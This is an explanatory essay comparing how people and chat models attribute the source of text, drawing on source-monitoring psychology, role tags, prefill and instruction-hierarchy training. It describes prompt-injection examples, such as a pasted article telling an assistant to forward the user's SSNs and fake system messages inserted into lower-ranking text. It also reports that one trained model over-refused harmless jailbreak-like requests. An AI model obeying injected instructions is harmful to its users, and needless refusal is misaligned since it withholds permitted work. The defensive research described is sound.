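# How people and language models tell where words came from: source tags versus content cues

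## Tags, cues and three meanings of "source"

Source attribution is the judgement, explicit or implicit, about where a piece of content came from. People do this constantly, for instance when they try to recall whether they heard some news from a friend or read it. Chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, face the same problem because a single input holds the user's words, the model's own earlier replies and any text other programs have fetched. A person or model can read the source from a label that came with the words, or infer it from what the words are like.

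The sentence "Please delete the old draft" could appear in three places in a conversation with a chat assistant. The user might type it as a request. It might appear in a tool result, the text an outside program returns when the assistant uses it to open a file or mailbox, in which case one colleague probably wrote it to another. Or it might appear in an assistant turn, because the user asked for help with a note to a co-author and the model drafted one. Deleting the file is the right response if the user asked for it, but could be a disaster if the words came from somebody's mailbox.

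A reader cannot tell these apart from the words alone, because users type, colleagues send and assistants draft short, polite imperatives like this one. The reader needs either a label or some surrounding text.

### What a tag or a cue can guarantee

A tag is an explicit source label attached to content, whatever the content is like. An article's byline is a tag, and so is the character's name before a speech in a play script. A cue is a property of the content itself, such as its style, topic, fluency or position, from which a reader can infer a source. If "Please delete the old draft" comes right after a tool call that opens a mailbox, its position is a cue that it came from the mailbox.

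A tag is only as reliable as the process that writes it, and it can be missing where it matters. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who pastes an article about productivity into a message and asks for a summary. The last line of the article asks the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any matches to an outside address. The whole message is tagged "user", and no tag marks where the user's own words stop and the article begins, so the assistant has only content cues to suggest that the user may not have meant the last line as a request. The Model Spec recommends that the assistant write the summary and ask whether the user meant that line.

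A tag can also be false, but the user of a commercial chat service usually cannot falsify it, because the provider's software adds the tags. If a user types something that looks like a tag, the software splits it into ordinary pieces of text, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), an essay on attacks that get a model to obey untrusted text.

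Cues have no such protection, since anyone can write like a user. Ye and colleagues compare judging a source by its style to guessing a stranger's profession from speech and dress instead of checking an ID. The word "User:" typed before a sentence on a web page is also a cue, even though it looks like a tag, because whoever wrote the page put it there as part of the content. Cues do have the advantage of staying with a sentence when someone copies it into another conversation, whereas the tag is lost.

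### How a chat reaches a model

A language model produces text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The context is the sequence of tokens the model uses to predict the next one. A chat is also a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run such models, explains. The system's standing instructions, the user's messages, the tool results and the model's replies are all part of that one sequence, although the chat appears on screen as separate speech bubbles.

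Apart from what training has fixed in its weights, the model has only that line to work from. If someone deletes an exchange from it, the model has no other record of the exchange or its source tags. Deletions are routine. Models have a maximum input length, and OpenAI notes that ChatGPT cuts long conversations down, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and that the user may not know which parts are gone. For its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI also advises developers to drop the model's earlier reasoning after it gives a final answer, unless that reasoning included tool calls.

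Role tags are the tokens that mark a stretch of text as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool output, and a chat template is the recipe for inserting them. In OpenAI's gpt-oss format, each message begins with a special marker, followed by a short header, a second marker, the content and a closing marker. In a user turn, the header before "Please delete the old draft" would contain the word "user". In a tool result, it would contain the tool's name, a note that the message is addressed to the assistant, and the name of a channel. In an assistant turn, it would contain "assistant" and a channel, either "final" for text meant for the user or "analysis" for the model's reasoning. The only recorded difference between the three placements is therefore a few tokens in the header.

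Models have to learn what these markers mean. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, a stage called pre-training that produces a base model. In post-training they adapt it for its job, partly by training it on conversations already formatted with role tags. The choice of markers is a convention, and Hugging Face illustrates this with two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B. Zephyr-7B has one marker for the user and another for the assistant. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses the user's messages between two markers and has no opening marker for the assistant, so the reply is whatever follows the closing marker. Hugging Face's guide warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

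Ye and colleagues recount that around 2020, a person who sent GPT-3 the question "What is 1+1?" might get "What is 2+2?" back, because the model continued whatever text it was given, and a list of sums was a plausible continuation. People started typing "User:" and "Assistant:" themselves, which worked because the model's pre-training data included written dialogues. ChatGPT turned this habit into tags that software inserts and users cannot change. If a programmer leaves out the tag that opens the assistant's turn, a chat model may still continue the user's message instead of answering it.

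### Assigned role, authorship and authority

The "source" of a piece of text in a chat can mean three things. Its assigned role is the source given by the role tags, regardless of who wrote it. Its authorship is who or what actually produced it. Its authority is how much weight it should carry, especially whether instructions in it should be followed.

OpenAI's Model Spec combines these meanings in one field, the "role" of a message. The role specifies the message's source, the "assistant" role is for text sampled from the model, and roles determine which instructions take priority in a conflict. But the meanings do not always coincide, because the "user" role is also a catch-all for data that a developer wants to supply, and developers may send "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated.

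| Where "Please delete the old draft" stands | Assigned role | Possible authors | Authority under the Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turn | user | the user, or whoever wrote a text that the user pasted | that of a user's instruction, but none if it is a quotation |
| Tool result | tool | a colleague, a stranger, or the model itself if it saved the file earlier | none, unless a higher instruction delegates some |
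| Assistant turn | assistant | the model, or a developer who supplied the turn | none |

Authority mostly follows the assigned role. In the Model Spec, fixed "root" rules come first, then system, developer and user instructions, then defaults that context can override. Assistant and tool messages have no authority, and neither does quoted text inside any other message. A user can give authority to a tool result, for example by asking the assistant to follow the instructions on a certain page. OpenAI's guide to the gpt-oss format differs slightly, ranking assistant text above tool output.

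In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the research paper behind their essay, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the assistant tag as a signal to trust the text and continue from it, and the reasoning tag as a signal to act on the conclusions. This is compatible with a rule that assistant messages have no authority. Under that rule, a model's earlier words may not overrule the user, but they can still strongly influence the model as premises that it builds on without checking them again. Reasoning would be of little use if the model couldn't build on it this way.

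### Prefill

A prefill is text in the assistant's role that the model did not generate, which makes it the clearest case of a role label that doesn't match the author. Most programmers use the word only for the opening of a reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* describes this technique, in which the developer writes the first words of the assistant's message and Claude continues from there. The purpose is usually harmless. For example, a developer who wants an answer in a strict data format can write the first bracket and field name, and the model will tend to complete the pattern.

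Suppose a developer writes "Please delete the old draft" at the start of the assistant's message, and the model continues with "and keep the version from Tuesday". The role tags attribute the whole sentence to the assistant, even though the developer wrote the first five words. Nothing in the sequence marks where the developer's words end, because the software leaves out the end-of-message marker so that the model will continue the message. A reader would have to look for a change in the writing. Hugging Face describes the same technique for reasoning, where a developer writes the first line of the model's private deliberation and the model continues from there.

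Anthropic no longer offers this for Claude 4.6 and later models, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the agent software maker Agno. Developers can still insert whole invented assistant turns. Anthropic's programming interface keeps no history between requests, so the developer sends the full conversation every time, and according to Anthropic's documentation, earlier turns need not have come from Claude. An invented assistant turn in the middle of a conversation is a prefill in the broad sense, and its tags are indistinguishable from those on a real turn.

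A provider can make its tags more reliable by checking the conversation history. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks, which they send back with the next request. For some accounts and models, the interface now rejects the request if the system prompt, the tools or the messages before such a block have changed in the meantime, unless the developer has asked for the affected blocks to be left out. According to Anthropic's technical page, the shared part of two successive requests should be identical to the byte. On that description, the check establishes that nobody has altered the history since the model produced the block, but a turn that a developer had invented before then would pass. The check also happens before the text reaches the model, so it doesn't make the model any more likely to rely on the tags.

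### Activations, attention and probes

To find out what a model relies on, researchers study its activations as well as its output. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The model represents each token as a long list of these numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. When it processes a token, it uses an operation called attention to mix in information from the activations of earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. A role tag can therefore influence how the model processes every later token, but nothing in attention guarantees that the tag will have more influence than the style of the words.

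A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. For each possible answer it multiplies every number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results, and it then converts the totals into probabilities. Ye and colleagues built role probes in this way, with five possible answers: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. If h<sub>t</sub> stands for the activations at token t, their score for reasoning (they call it "CoTness", after "chain of thought") is

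CoTness(t) = P(CoT | h<sub>t</sub>),

which is the probability, according to the probe, that the model represents the token as part of its own reasoning. Corresponding scores exist for the other roles.

In real chats, text with a user tag mostly reads like a question or a request, so a probe trained on chats could learn the style instead of the tag. Ye and colleagues therefore took passages of ordinary web text, 1,250 sequences for each model, and wrapped each passage in each of the five role tags. Because the content was the same under every tag, the probe could separate the classes only by the tag's effect. "Please delete the old draft" would have been a poor training item because it already sounds like a user.

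A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can read some information from the model's activations, but not that the model uses that information when it writes its answer. Evidence of use has to come from elsewhere, for instance from changing the text and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

### What is in dispute

Most psychologists of memory accept the source-monitoring framework, which holds that people retrieve no label with a memory and infer its source from the memory's qualities. Whether people ever store something like a tag as well is less settled. Everyone agrees that chat models receive source tags, but not on whether the models use them. Developers who rank instructions by role assume that they do, while Ye and colleagues maintain that models go by how text sounds, even when its style conflicts with the tag. People also disagree about what kind of failure it is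 when a model acts on a stranger's "Please delete the old draft" as if the user had asked. In a person this would be called a lapse of memory, and one could say the same of the model, but the tag may still be in its context. The model may have failed to read the tag, given it too little weight, or represented the role correctly and obeyed the wrong party anyway. Ye and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from the output alone whether a model misperceived a role or ignored it. The model may also have read the tag correctly when the tag itself was wrong, as when a user pastes in an article and its last line is tagged as the user's own words.

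## People: inferred sources and the case for stored tags

A person who remembers the words "Please delete the old draft" a week later has to infer where they came from, because the memory has no label recording the source. According to the source-monitoring framework, the person relies on whatever else comes back with the words, such as a voice, the look of a screen or the effort of phrasing the request politely.

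Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out the first version in 1981 to explain what they called reality monitoring, which is how people tell what happened from what they only imagined. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay extended the framework to other judgements, such as which of two people said something. They connected it to errors in eyewitness testimony, unconscious plagiarism, and mistaking something from a novel for fact.

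*Monitoring what is real*, a study of how people tell real events from imagined ones, lists the kinds of detail a memory can hold: place and time, sensory qualities such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of the mental operations, such as reasoning, that took place as it formed. On average, memories of perceived events have more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events have more traces of mental operations. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that it was on the radio. Johnson and Raye suggested that people either weigh and combine such features or compare the memory with earlier ones of a similar kind. Because the features differ only on average, people can mistake a vivid daydream for a real event, or a dull event for something they only thought about.

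People make most of these judgements quickly and without noticing. They can also stop and check, by trying to recall more or by asking whether the source is plausible. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of a person deciding whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it. According to the entry, a mental experience *typically* has no single tag of its source. This allows for exceptions, so it is a slightly weaker claim than that memories have no labels at all.

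### Knowing what a speaker would say

If a person remembers a remark about surgery and knows that one of two speakers was a doctor and the other a lawyer, the doctor is the more likely source. Ute Bayen and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning in two experiments published in 2000. In each, two sources presented information that people would expect from one of them and find somewhat surprising from the other. Participants later saw old and new items and labeled each "source A", "source B" or "new". They identified an item's source better when they would expect the item from that source.

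This could have happened because people remember expected pairings better, or because they remember expected and unexpected pairings equally well and guess the expected source when they have forgotten. The percentage of correct answers can't distinguish these explanations, since lucky guesses and memories both count as correct. Psychologists therefore use a model that breaks each answer into steps. *Source memory for advertisements* explains the parts. Item recognition is knowing that a statement is old. Source memory is the probability of being able to identify the source of a recognised statement. Source guessing is a bias towards one source regardless of the true source.

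Let d be the probability that a participant remembers the source of a recognised item, and a the probability of guessing the expected source when they do not remember. Then, among recognised items,

P(correct | item came from the expected source) = d + (1 − d)a

P(correct | item came from the unexpected source) = d + (1 − d)(1 − a).

Suppose, as an invented example, that d is 0.4 for every item and a is 0.75. Participants will correctly identify the source of 85% of the expected items and 55% of the unexpected ones, although they remember the source equally often for both. The gap is (1 − d)(2a − 1), so it shrinks as source memory improves and disappears when people always remember the source.

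Bayen and colleagues fitted a fuller model, which also allows for guessing that an item is old, and concluded that participants who didn't remember the source guessed the expected one. A later article, *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?*, takes their result to mean that expectations affect guessing but not the ability to remember the source. *Stereotypes as Source-Monitoring Cues* reports a pattern that fits the formula. Participants wrongly attributed stereotypical behaviour to a target person more often than behaviour that went against the stereotype, but only when the original source was hard to determine and their recollection was impaired.

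Jason Hicks and Gabriel Cockman (2003) varied when people learned the speakers' professions. Some participants knew them while studying the statements, and others learned them only at the test. For the second group, the professions could not have affected how the statements were stored. Yet this group still used the professions to decide who had said what, and relied on them more than the first group did. It is hard to explain why information learned later would change people's attributions if they simply read off a stored label.

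*Schematic knowledge changes what judgments of learning predict* reports the same advantage for people who knew in advance. Participants learned the two speakers' occupations either before or after studying their statements, and rated how well they expected to remember each one. Those who learned the occupations beforehand less often misattributed a statement to the speaker whose job it suited. One possible reason is that people who know a speaker is a lawyer notice when she talks about surgery and make an effort to remember it.

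Another possible reason is how people guess. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* explains that participants who have seen how often each source produces each type of item tend to guess in the same proportions. Someone who has noticed the lawyer giving half of the medical statements has little reason to credit them all to the doctor, but a person who learns the professions at the test can guess only from general knowledge of doctors and lawyers.

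### Mental effort

Thinking of a word takes effort that hearing it doesn't, and that effort can leave a trace in memory. Johnson, Raye, Mary Ann Foley and Hugh Foley (1981) had participants generate some words from cues and gave them others. The participants later had to say where each word had come from. They were better at identifying words they had generated, especially when the words had been harder to generate. When they mistook a new word for an old one, they tended to say that someone else had supplied it. The researchers called this the "it had to be you" effect. When a word feels familiar but people don't remember thinking of it, it seems to them to have come from the other person.

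This tendency is informative because a new word has no source in the experiment, so no tag could have pointed to the other person. Participants treated the absence of any trace of effort as evidence that the word came from the other person.

An experiment with drawings supports the same point. Participants saw abstract symmetrical shapes, some whole and some only as halves, and one group was told to imagine the halves as complete. When the shapes were symmetrical about a vertical axis, which makes the missing half easier to picture, this group had more trouble than a control group remembering whether they had seen a half or a whole. Imagining made no difference for shapes symmetrical about a horizontal axis. Johnson and Raye's account predicts this, because easy imagining leaves few traces of mental work, so the memory resembles one of seeing.

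People weigh the effort cue against others, such as sensory detail. Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988) found that people more often confused imagined words with words another person had really spoken when they had been asked to imagine them in that person's voice rather than their own. People generated the imagined words themselves in both cases, but the words imagined in another person's voice came with sensory detail that suggested the wrong source. Whether a language model has any counterpart to the effort cue depends on whether it has access to what it was about to say.

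### Fluency mistaken for familiarity

Fluency is the ease with which a person processes something. People read a word more easily when they have seen it recently, so ease is a fair sign that they have seen the word before. But ease can have other causes, and Larry Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse (1989) designed an experiment in which people would get the cause wrong.

Their participants studied a list of words and then took a recognition test. Just before each test word, another word appeared on the screen, either the same as the test word or different. In one condition it flashed too briefly for participants to notice, and in another it stayed long enough for them to read. When participants did not notice the earlier word, a match made them more likely to say that a new test word had been on the list. When they could read it, a match made them less likely to say so.

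The matching word made the test word easier to read in both conditions. People who were unaware of the matching word attributed this ease to the study list, while people who had seen it attributed the ease to what they had just read and apparently over-corrected. So a feeling of ease does not identify its source, and its effect on the judgement depends on what other explanation the person has. A loose counterpart in a language model is low surprisal, which means that the model assigns a piece of text a high probability.

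Jacoby and Whitehouse showed that fluency can lead people to think they have met a word before, which is different from misjudging who said it. People can recognise an item without being able to identify its source. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes that source tests are harder than item tests and that poor attention during learning harms source memory more than item memory. When people have to answer at a signal, they can also tell old pictures from new before they can tell whether they saw a picture or imagined it.

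### Questions that make people check

Lindsay and Johnson (1989) showed participants a picture of a scene and then gave them a written description of it. For some participants, the description mentioned objects that were not in the picture. One group then took an ordinary recognition test, answering yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture. The other group said whether they remembered each object from the picture, the text, both or neither.

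On the yes-or-no test, people who had read the misleading description more often claimed to have seen the suggested objects than people who had not read it. This difference went away on the source test. Both tests followed the same picture and text, so people who made the errors must often have remembered enough to avoid them. People can answer a yes-or-no question based on familiarity, and an object from the text does feel familiar. The source test's four-way question made them consider where that familiarity came from.

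Source questions do not always work this well. Maria Zaragoza and Sean Lane (1994) found that people given misleading suggestions sometimes said they remembered seeing the suggested items, even when the test asked about source. They made this error more often when the suggestions came in questions about the event than when the suggestions came in a narrative they read. Answering a question about a scene probably makes people picture it, which supplies the visual detail that a real memory would have.

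Lindsay and Johnson's result is compatible with stored tags, because the four-way question could have prompted people to read a tag that they ignored when answering the yes-or-no question. But the result does show that a wrong attribution is poor evidence that the source information is no longer in memory.

### Markers on lists and on beliefs

Theories of memory have often included something like a tag, because some tasks seem to require one. If a list in an experiment contains the word "dog", participants already know the word, but they have to remember that it was on this list. John Anderson and Gordon Bower (1972) modelled memory as a network of words and associations, in which studying a list links each of its words to a marker for that list. To recall the list, a person follows associations from one word to the next and reports the words that have the marker. To recognise a word, the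 person goes straight to it and checks for the marker.

This comes close to a tag in the strict sense. The link forms when the person studies the word, it indicates where the word occurred, and it does not depend on what "dog" means or sounds like. But in Anderson and Bower's account, the marker stood for elements of the context in which the person learned the list, such as the surroundings and passing thoughts. A person decided whether a word had been on the list by how much of this context the word brought back. Anderson and Bower also found that people got worse at identifying which words were on the latest list as they learned more lists from the same pool of words. Successive lists share much of their context, so their markers are easy to confuse. This kind of judgement depends on the amount of contextual detail and fails when contexts are alike, which makes it very similar to what Johnson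 and colleagues describe.

In 1979, Arthur Graesser and colleagues proposed a different sort of tag to explain how people remember stories about routine events. They suggested that a person who hears about a restaurant meal stores a pointer to their general knowledge of restaurant visits, plus tags for anything unusual. That would explain why people can hardly tell whether a story mentioned the customer reading the menu, but do remember whether it mentioned something odd. These tags separate what the story contained from what the listener filled in. However, ordinary events don't get a tag, so tagging depends on the content, which should not be true of a source tag in the strict sense.

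Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (2000) gave the most thorough argument for source tags in *Consider the Source*. They observe that much of the information people use is true only within limits. "It is raining" may have been true yesterday, or in a story, or according to someone who lies. A mind that stored only the sentence would draw false conclusions from it. Cosmides and Tooby propose that the mind can store a proposition along with a tag recording who holds it and with what attitude, as in "Fred believes that it is raining". The tag keeps the proposition separate from the person's own beliefs until there is reason to accept it. If Fred later turns out to be a liar, a person who kept the tag can also go back and doubt everything he said.

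These would be tags in the full sense, because the same sentence could be tagged with Fred's name or anyone else's. The argument for them is mostly about what a mind needs, though, and people might meet that need in another way. Someone who finds out that Fred lies can try to recall which things he said, using his voice, the setting and the sort of thing he would say, and doubt those. This method would sometimes fail, but that fits how people behave, since they often keep a belief long after forgetting who gave it to them.

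Fiction is a good test, since everybody has to keep what they read in novels separate from what they know. *Memory of Fictional Information* describes how early research on text comprehension explained this by links in memory between the information and the story it came from, while later research treated it as source monitoring. The article points out a gap in this research, which is that one source can contain both fact and fiction, as a children's science book with a talking animal does, so knowing the source isn't enough to tell which parts are true. People also know that unicorns are fictional without connecting this to any particular book. Cosmides and Tooby could reply that the mind has tags for truth as well as for source. That may be right, but then a person can know that something is fictional without having kept a record of where they read it.

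### The signal that marks one's own actions

Corollary discharge is a better candidate because it comes from the act of producing something. *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech* describes how it works. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also makes a copy of the command, called an efference copy, and uses it to predict what the person is about to feel or hear. It then compares the prediction with the sensory input and passes on the difference. An accurate prediction leaves little difference, so the brain responds less to the person's own voice than to the same sound from outside. Someone else's perfect imitation of that voice would lack this signal, because the listener's brain would not have sent the command to speak.

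Researchers usually measure the effect with tones, because they can control them exactly. In one condition the participant presses a button and hears a tone, in another the same tone plays without a press, and in a third the participant presses and hears nothing. Researchers subtract the brain activity in the third condition from that in the first to remove the part due to movement, then compare the responses to the two tones. *The auditory brain in action*, a review of this research, traces the finding to a 1973 experiment by Schafer and Marcus and describes it as robust in recordings of brain activity. It is less clear whether people also experience their own sounds differently, because there are fewer studies and their results are mixed.

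This signal may fail in people with schizophrenia who hear voices. On this explanation, the voices are the person's own thoughts, which seem to come from someone else because the corollary discharge isn't working. *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech* reports that studies have consistently found a weaker reduction in patients' brain responses to their own speech. But to explain the voices, the mechanism must also apply to silent speech, where no sound reaches the ear.

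*Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech* tested this by having people say a speech sound in their heads at the exact moment an audible sound played. The brain's response to the audible sound was smaller, but only when it matched the sound they were silently producing. The paper concluded that silent speech has an efference copy with detailed auditory content. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* had argued that earlier recordings of the brain's response to sounds during inner speech do not support the traditional account, even if the motor system treats inner and spoken words alike. Research on how the effect arises continues, for example in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression* (Whitford, Godwin and colleagues, 2026).

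The matching experiment also counts against calling corollary discharge a tag. The audible sound came from the equipment, yet the brain's response was reduced as it is for self-produced sounds, because the sound matched the brain's prediction. A tag would have identified the source correctly whatever the sound was like. Corollary discharge compares expected content with actual content, so an outside source that supplies the expected content at the right moment can produce the same result. It is still much harder to fake than a style, since the outside source has to match a prediction made inside another person's head.

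The reduction in the tone experiments is also brief. It occurs within about 90 to 400 milliseconds of the sound, whereas source-monitoring research tests what people can tell minutes or weeks later. Corollary discharge could help memory only if it left a lasting trace. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, a pooled analysis of brain-imaging studies, describes reality monitoring as closely tied to the ability to tell one's own actions and thoughts from other people's. In its model, a higher-level mechanism combines sensory signals with signals of cognitive control to reach a judgement. A trace of having initiated something would be one more piece of evidence for that judgement.

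Errors in memory for actions suggest that such a trace, if it exists, is not enough for people to identify the source reliably. People who watch someone else perform an action sometimes later remember doing it themselves. One explanation is that watching makes them simulate the movement, which leaves a motor trace like that of a real action. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* found that people also make the opposite mistake and remember their own actions as ones they had watched. It attributes both errors to source monitoring. People confuse doing with watching because both leave memories of the same body parts, movements and manner of performance. If performing an action left a reliable "mine" tag, people should rarely attribute their own actions to someone else.

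### How source monitoring answers the tag theories

A tag theory can explain much of the evidence for inference by adding that tags are sometimes lost. A person then reads the tag if it is there and otherwise guesses from what they know. The results of Bayen and colleagues fit this version quite well, because their model separates remembering a source from guessing it, and expectations changed only the guessing. But the model's parameter for remembering the source, d, does not distinguish remembering a tag from remembering a voice or a face.

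The errors people make are stronger evidence against a simple tag. Chad Dodson, Paul Holland and Arthur Shimamura (1998) found that people often remember part of a source. Their participants heard words from male and female speakers, and when they picked the wrong speaker, they still tended to pick one of the right sex. A single tag wouldn't explain this, because a person who lost it should know nothing about the source. Separate tags for sex, place and time could explain it, but they would be hard to tell apart from the features that Johnson and colleagues propose.

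Timing also suggests that people infer sources rather than retrieve stored tags. When people have to answer at a signal, their accuracy in identifying pictures rises sooner for those they imagined than for those they saw. Tags of the same kind would probably become available at about the same speed, while memories that contain different amounts of sensory and cognitive detail may well not.

Tags should also help people search their memories. Someone trying to recall what Sam said could search only the memories tagged "Sam". Five experiments tested whether people can restrict retrieval to one source. The first found evidence that they can, and the next three found no significant effect. The fifth, in which material from the two sources was perceptibly different, again showed the expected pattern. This is weak evidence either way, but it suggests that people restrict their search most easily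 when they can search by a perceptual quality.

This evidence leaves open whether people sometimes store a source explicitly. A poor score on a source test may mean only that the test did not help people retrieve what they had stored. Standard tests present each item in a neutral form, but *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory* (Symeonidou and Kuhlmann, 2021) introduced a test that reinstates source information to make stored sources easier to retrieve. People can also set out to remember a label. In *Source memory for advertisements*, participants read statements about products, labelled either as advertising or as press releases from an independent testing institute, and were later tested on the labels. By then they could consult only their memory of having read a label, and source-monitoring theorists can treat that memory like any other. A person who recalls thinking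 "this was an advert" still has to judge whether the thought dates from when they read the statement or has only just occurred to them because the statement sounds like an advert.

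## The view that models go by their role tags

Unlike a person relying on memory, a chat model still has the source label in its context, and developers generally expect it to use that label. They expect the role tag to determine whether the model treats "Please delete the old draft" as a request or as part of somebody's mail, even if the sentence sounds like something a user would write.

### How a tag reaches the words after it

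A role tag appears at the edge of a turn. In the gpt-oss format, the word "user" is in the header, a few tokens before "draft". In a long tool result, the header may be thousands of tokens back. The word "draft" has no role of its own, because the model starts from each token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and the embedding of "draft" is the same in every role.

The role has to reach the word through attention. In simplified form, attention updates the activations of token t like this:

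new h<sub>t</sub> = h<sub>t</sub> + Σ<sub>s ≤ t</sub> a<sub>t,s</sub> V h<sub>s</sub>

Here a<sub>t,s</sub> is the weight that token t gives to token s, and V is a learned matrix that determines what information is passed on. If the surrounding text is the same, the model can represent "draft" differently in a user turn and a tool result only if some layer gives weight to the header, or to a word like "Please" whose representation already contains the role. Later layers then have to preserve this information along with everything else they compute about the word.

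The sum covers only token t and the tokens before it, so a token's activations can't depend on anything that comes later. When the model chooses its next word, though, it can draw on every token in its context. If a user pastes in a letter and then adds "my landlord wrote that", the words of the letter keep the activations they already had, but later tokens can combine the letter with the remark. Similarly, the marker that closes a message can't affect the words inside it, but it can collect information about the message and its role for later tokens to use.

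The model also has no separate record of who is speaking. It has to compute the role anew for every token, and in a conversation with a dozen turns it has to find the header that applies. Some experimental designs avoid this by adding a role signal to each token, but ordinary chat templates don't.

### Training models to rank instructions by role

Early chat models had role tags but often gave them little weight. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that this was a main reason attacks on models worked. They compared the situation to a computer that runs every program with full access to the system, including programs written by strangers. Their remedy was to train models to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above the model's own output and text from tools.

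They taught this with two opposite methods. For instructions that agreed with the developer's, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different rank and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For instructions that conflicted with the developer's, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting instructions. If the system message asked for the main verbs in a text, and the text was an instruction to become a greeting bot, the right answer was a list of the main verbs in that instruction.

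Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained without them. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had left out of the training data. Explaining the hierarchy to the model in a system message was much less effective. The researchers still expected powerful attacks to succeed.

The model could have made these gains without using the tags. The attacks were in lower-ranking messages, but they also tended to look like attacks, so the model may have learned to recognize them by their content. This seems to have happened to some extent, since the trained model was more likely than the comparison model to refuse harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules.

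OpenAI's researchers have since refined the policy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank the roles in the order system, developer, user, tool, and define what a model should do in a conflict. Let B<sub>0</sub> be the set of all possible responses, and C<sub>i</sub> the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ C<sub>i</sub> if that set is not empty, and B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> otherwise.

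If the system message protects a PIN, a user's request for an answer in Spanish narrows the set of acceptable responses. A request for the PIN would leave no acceptable response, so the model ignores it. An instruction's rank depends only on the role it comes from, not on its wording.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses and receives a score for each. In every task, a higher-ranking message contained a simple rule, such as that the response must include a certain word, and a program checked whether the response followed it. In most tasks, a second model wrote a lower-ranking message designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. The share of responses that followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 tests.

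Some of the training tasks contained harmless requests written to look forbidden, and the model lost points for refusing them, which made it harder to succeed just by recognising text that looked like an attack. The trained model also got better at resisting a kind of attack that was not in its training, in which a fake system message is inserted into a lower-ranking message. But in the tasks with a conflict, the attack was always in the lower-ranking message, so the tag and the content still indicated the same answer.

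Ranking by role is now common practice. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes existing methods as assigning trust by predefined role labels. The Model Spec's ranking, too, works only if the model can tell which kind of message an instruction is in. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

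### The same text in three roles

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested 25 open-weight models from 14 developers by placing identical text under different tags, as Ye and colleagues had done for their role probes. They wrote 150 short neutral texts, such as a description of a ledger page with three entries. None contained an instruction, a role name or a word like "I" or "you". Using each model's own chat template, they put each text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message in turn. In the main version of the experiment, the message containing the text came first, followed by a user message with a question.

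They then measured how far apart the activations for the three versions were. If D<sub>AU</sub> is the distance between the assistant and user versions of a text, and D<sub>AS</sub> and D<sub>US</sub> are the other two distances, the distance ratio for the assistant role is

R<sub>A</sub> = D<sub>US</sub> / ((D<sub>AU</sub> + D<sub>AS</sub>) / 2).

R<sub>A</sub> is 1 when all three versions are equally far apart, and 0.25 when the assistant version is four times as far from the other two as they are from each other. The user and system roles have ratios of the same form. Li and colleagues counted a layer as carrying a self-index if R<sub>A</sub> was the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80% of the 75 texts they had set aside for testing. They measured this both on the message and at the point where the model begins its answer, and a layer could meet the threshold in either place. They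 counted a model as having a self-index if any layer after the first third of its depth carried one, and 13 of the 25 models did.

In Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba, the assistant version stood apart from the user and system versions at all 64 layers. The embeddings of the words "assistant", "user" and "system" are almost equally far apart in this model, with an R<sub>A</sub> of 0.98, so "assistant" doesn't start out farther from the other two. After the first layer, R<sub>A</sub> for the text of the message was already 0.26, so one round of attention was enough to carry the role from the header to the text.

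The difference also lasted through each message, though not equally for all roles. Li and colleagues compared its size in the first and last thirds of each message. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the others was 99% as large in the last third as in the first, while the difference between the user and system versions was 50% as large. Changing an ordinary word in a sentence before the text, such as "hospital" to "school", made a difference that shrank to 39% of its size. These messages were only about 50 to 65 tokens long, though, and a web page or a mailbox can be far longer.

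The test for a self-index is easier to pass than it may seem. The header changes in the same way for every text, so one of the three roles may well be the odd one out every time, and in some models that could be the assistant by chance. The test also sets no minimum size for the gap. Li and colleagues therefore looked at how much the role changed the model's predictions of the next token, using a standard measure of the divergence between two sets of probabilities. If δ is a small difference between two states in the last layer, the divergence is roughly

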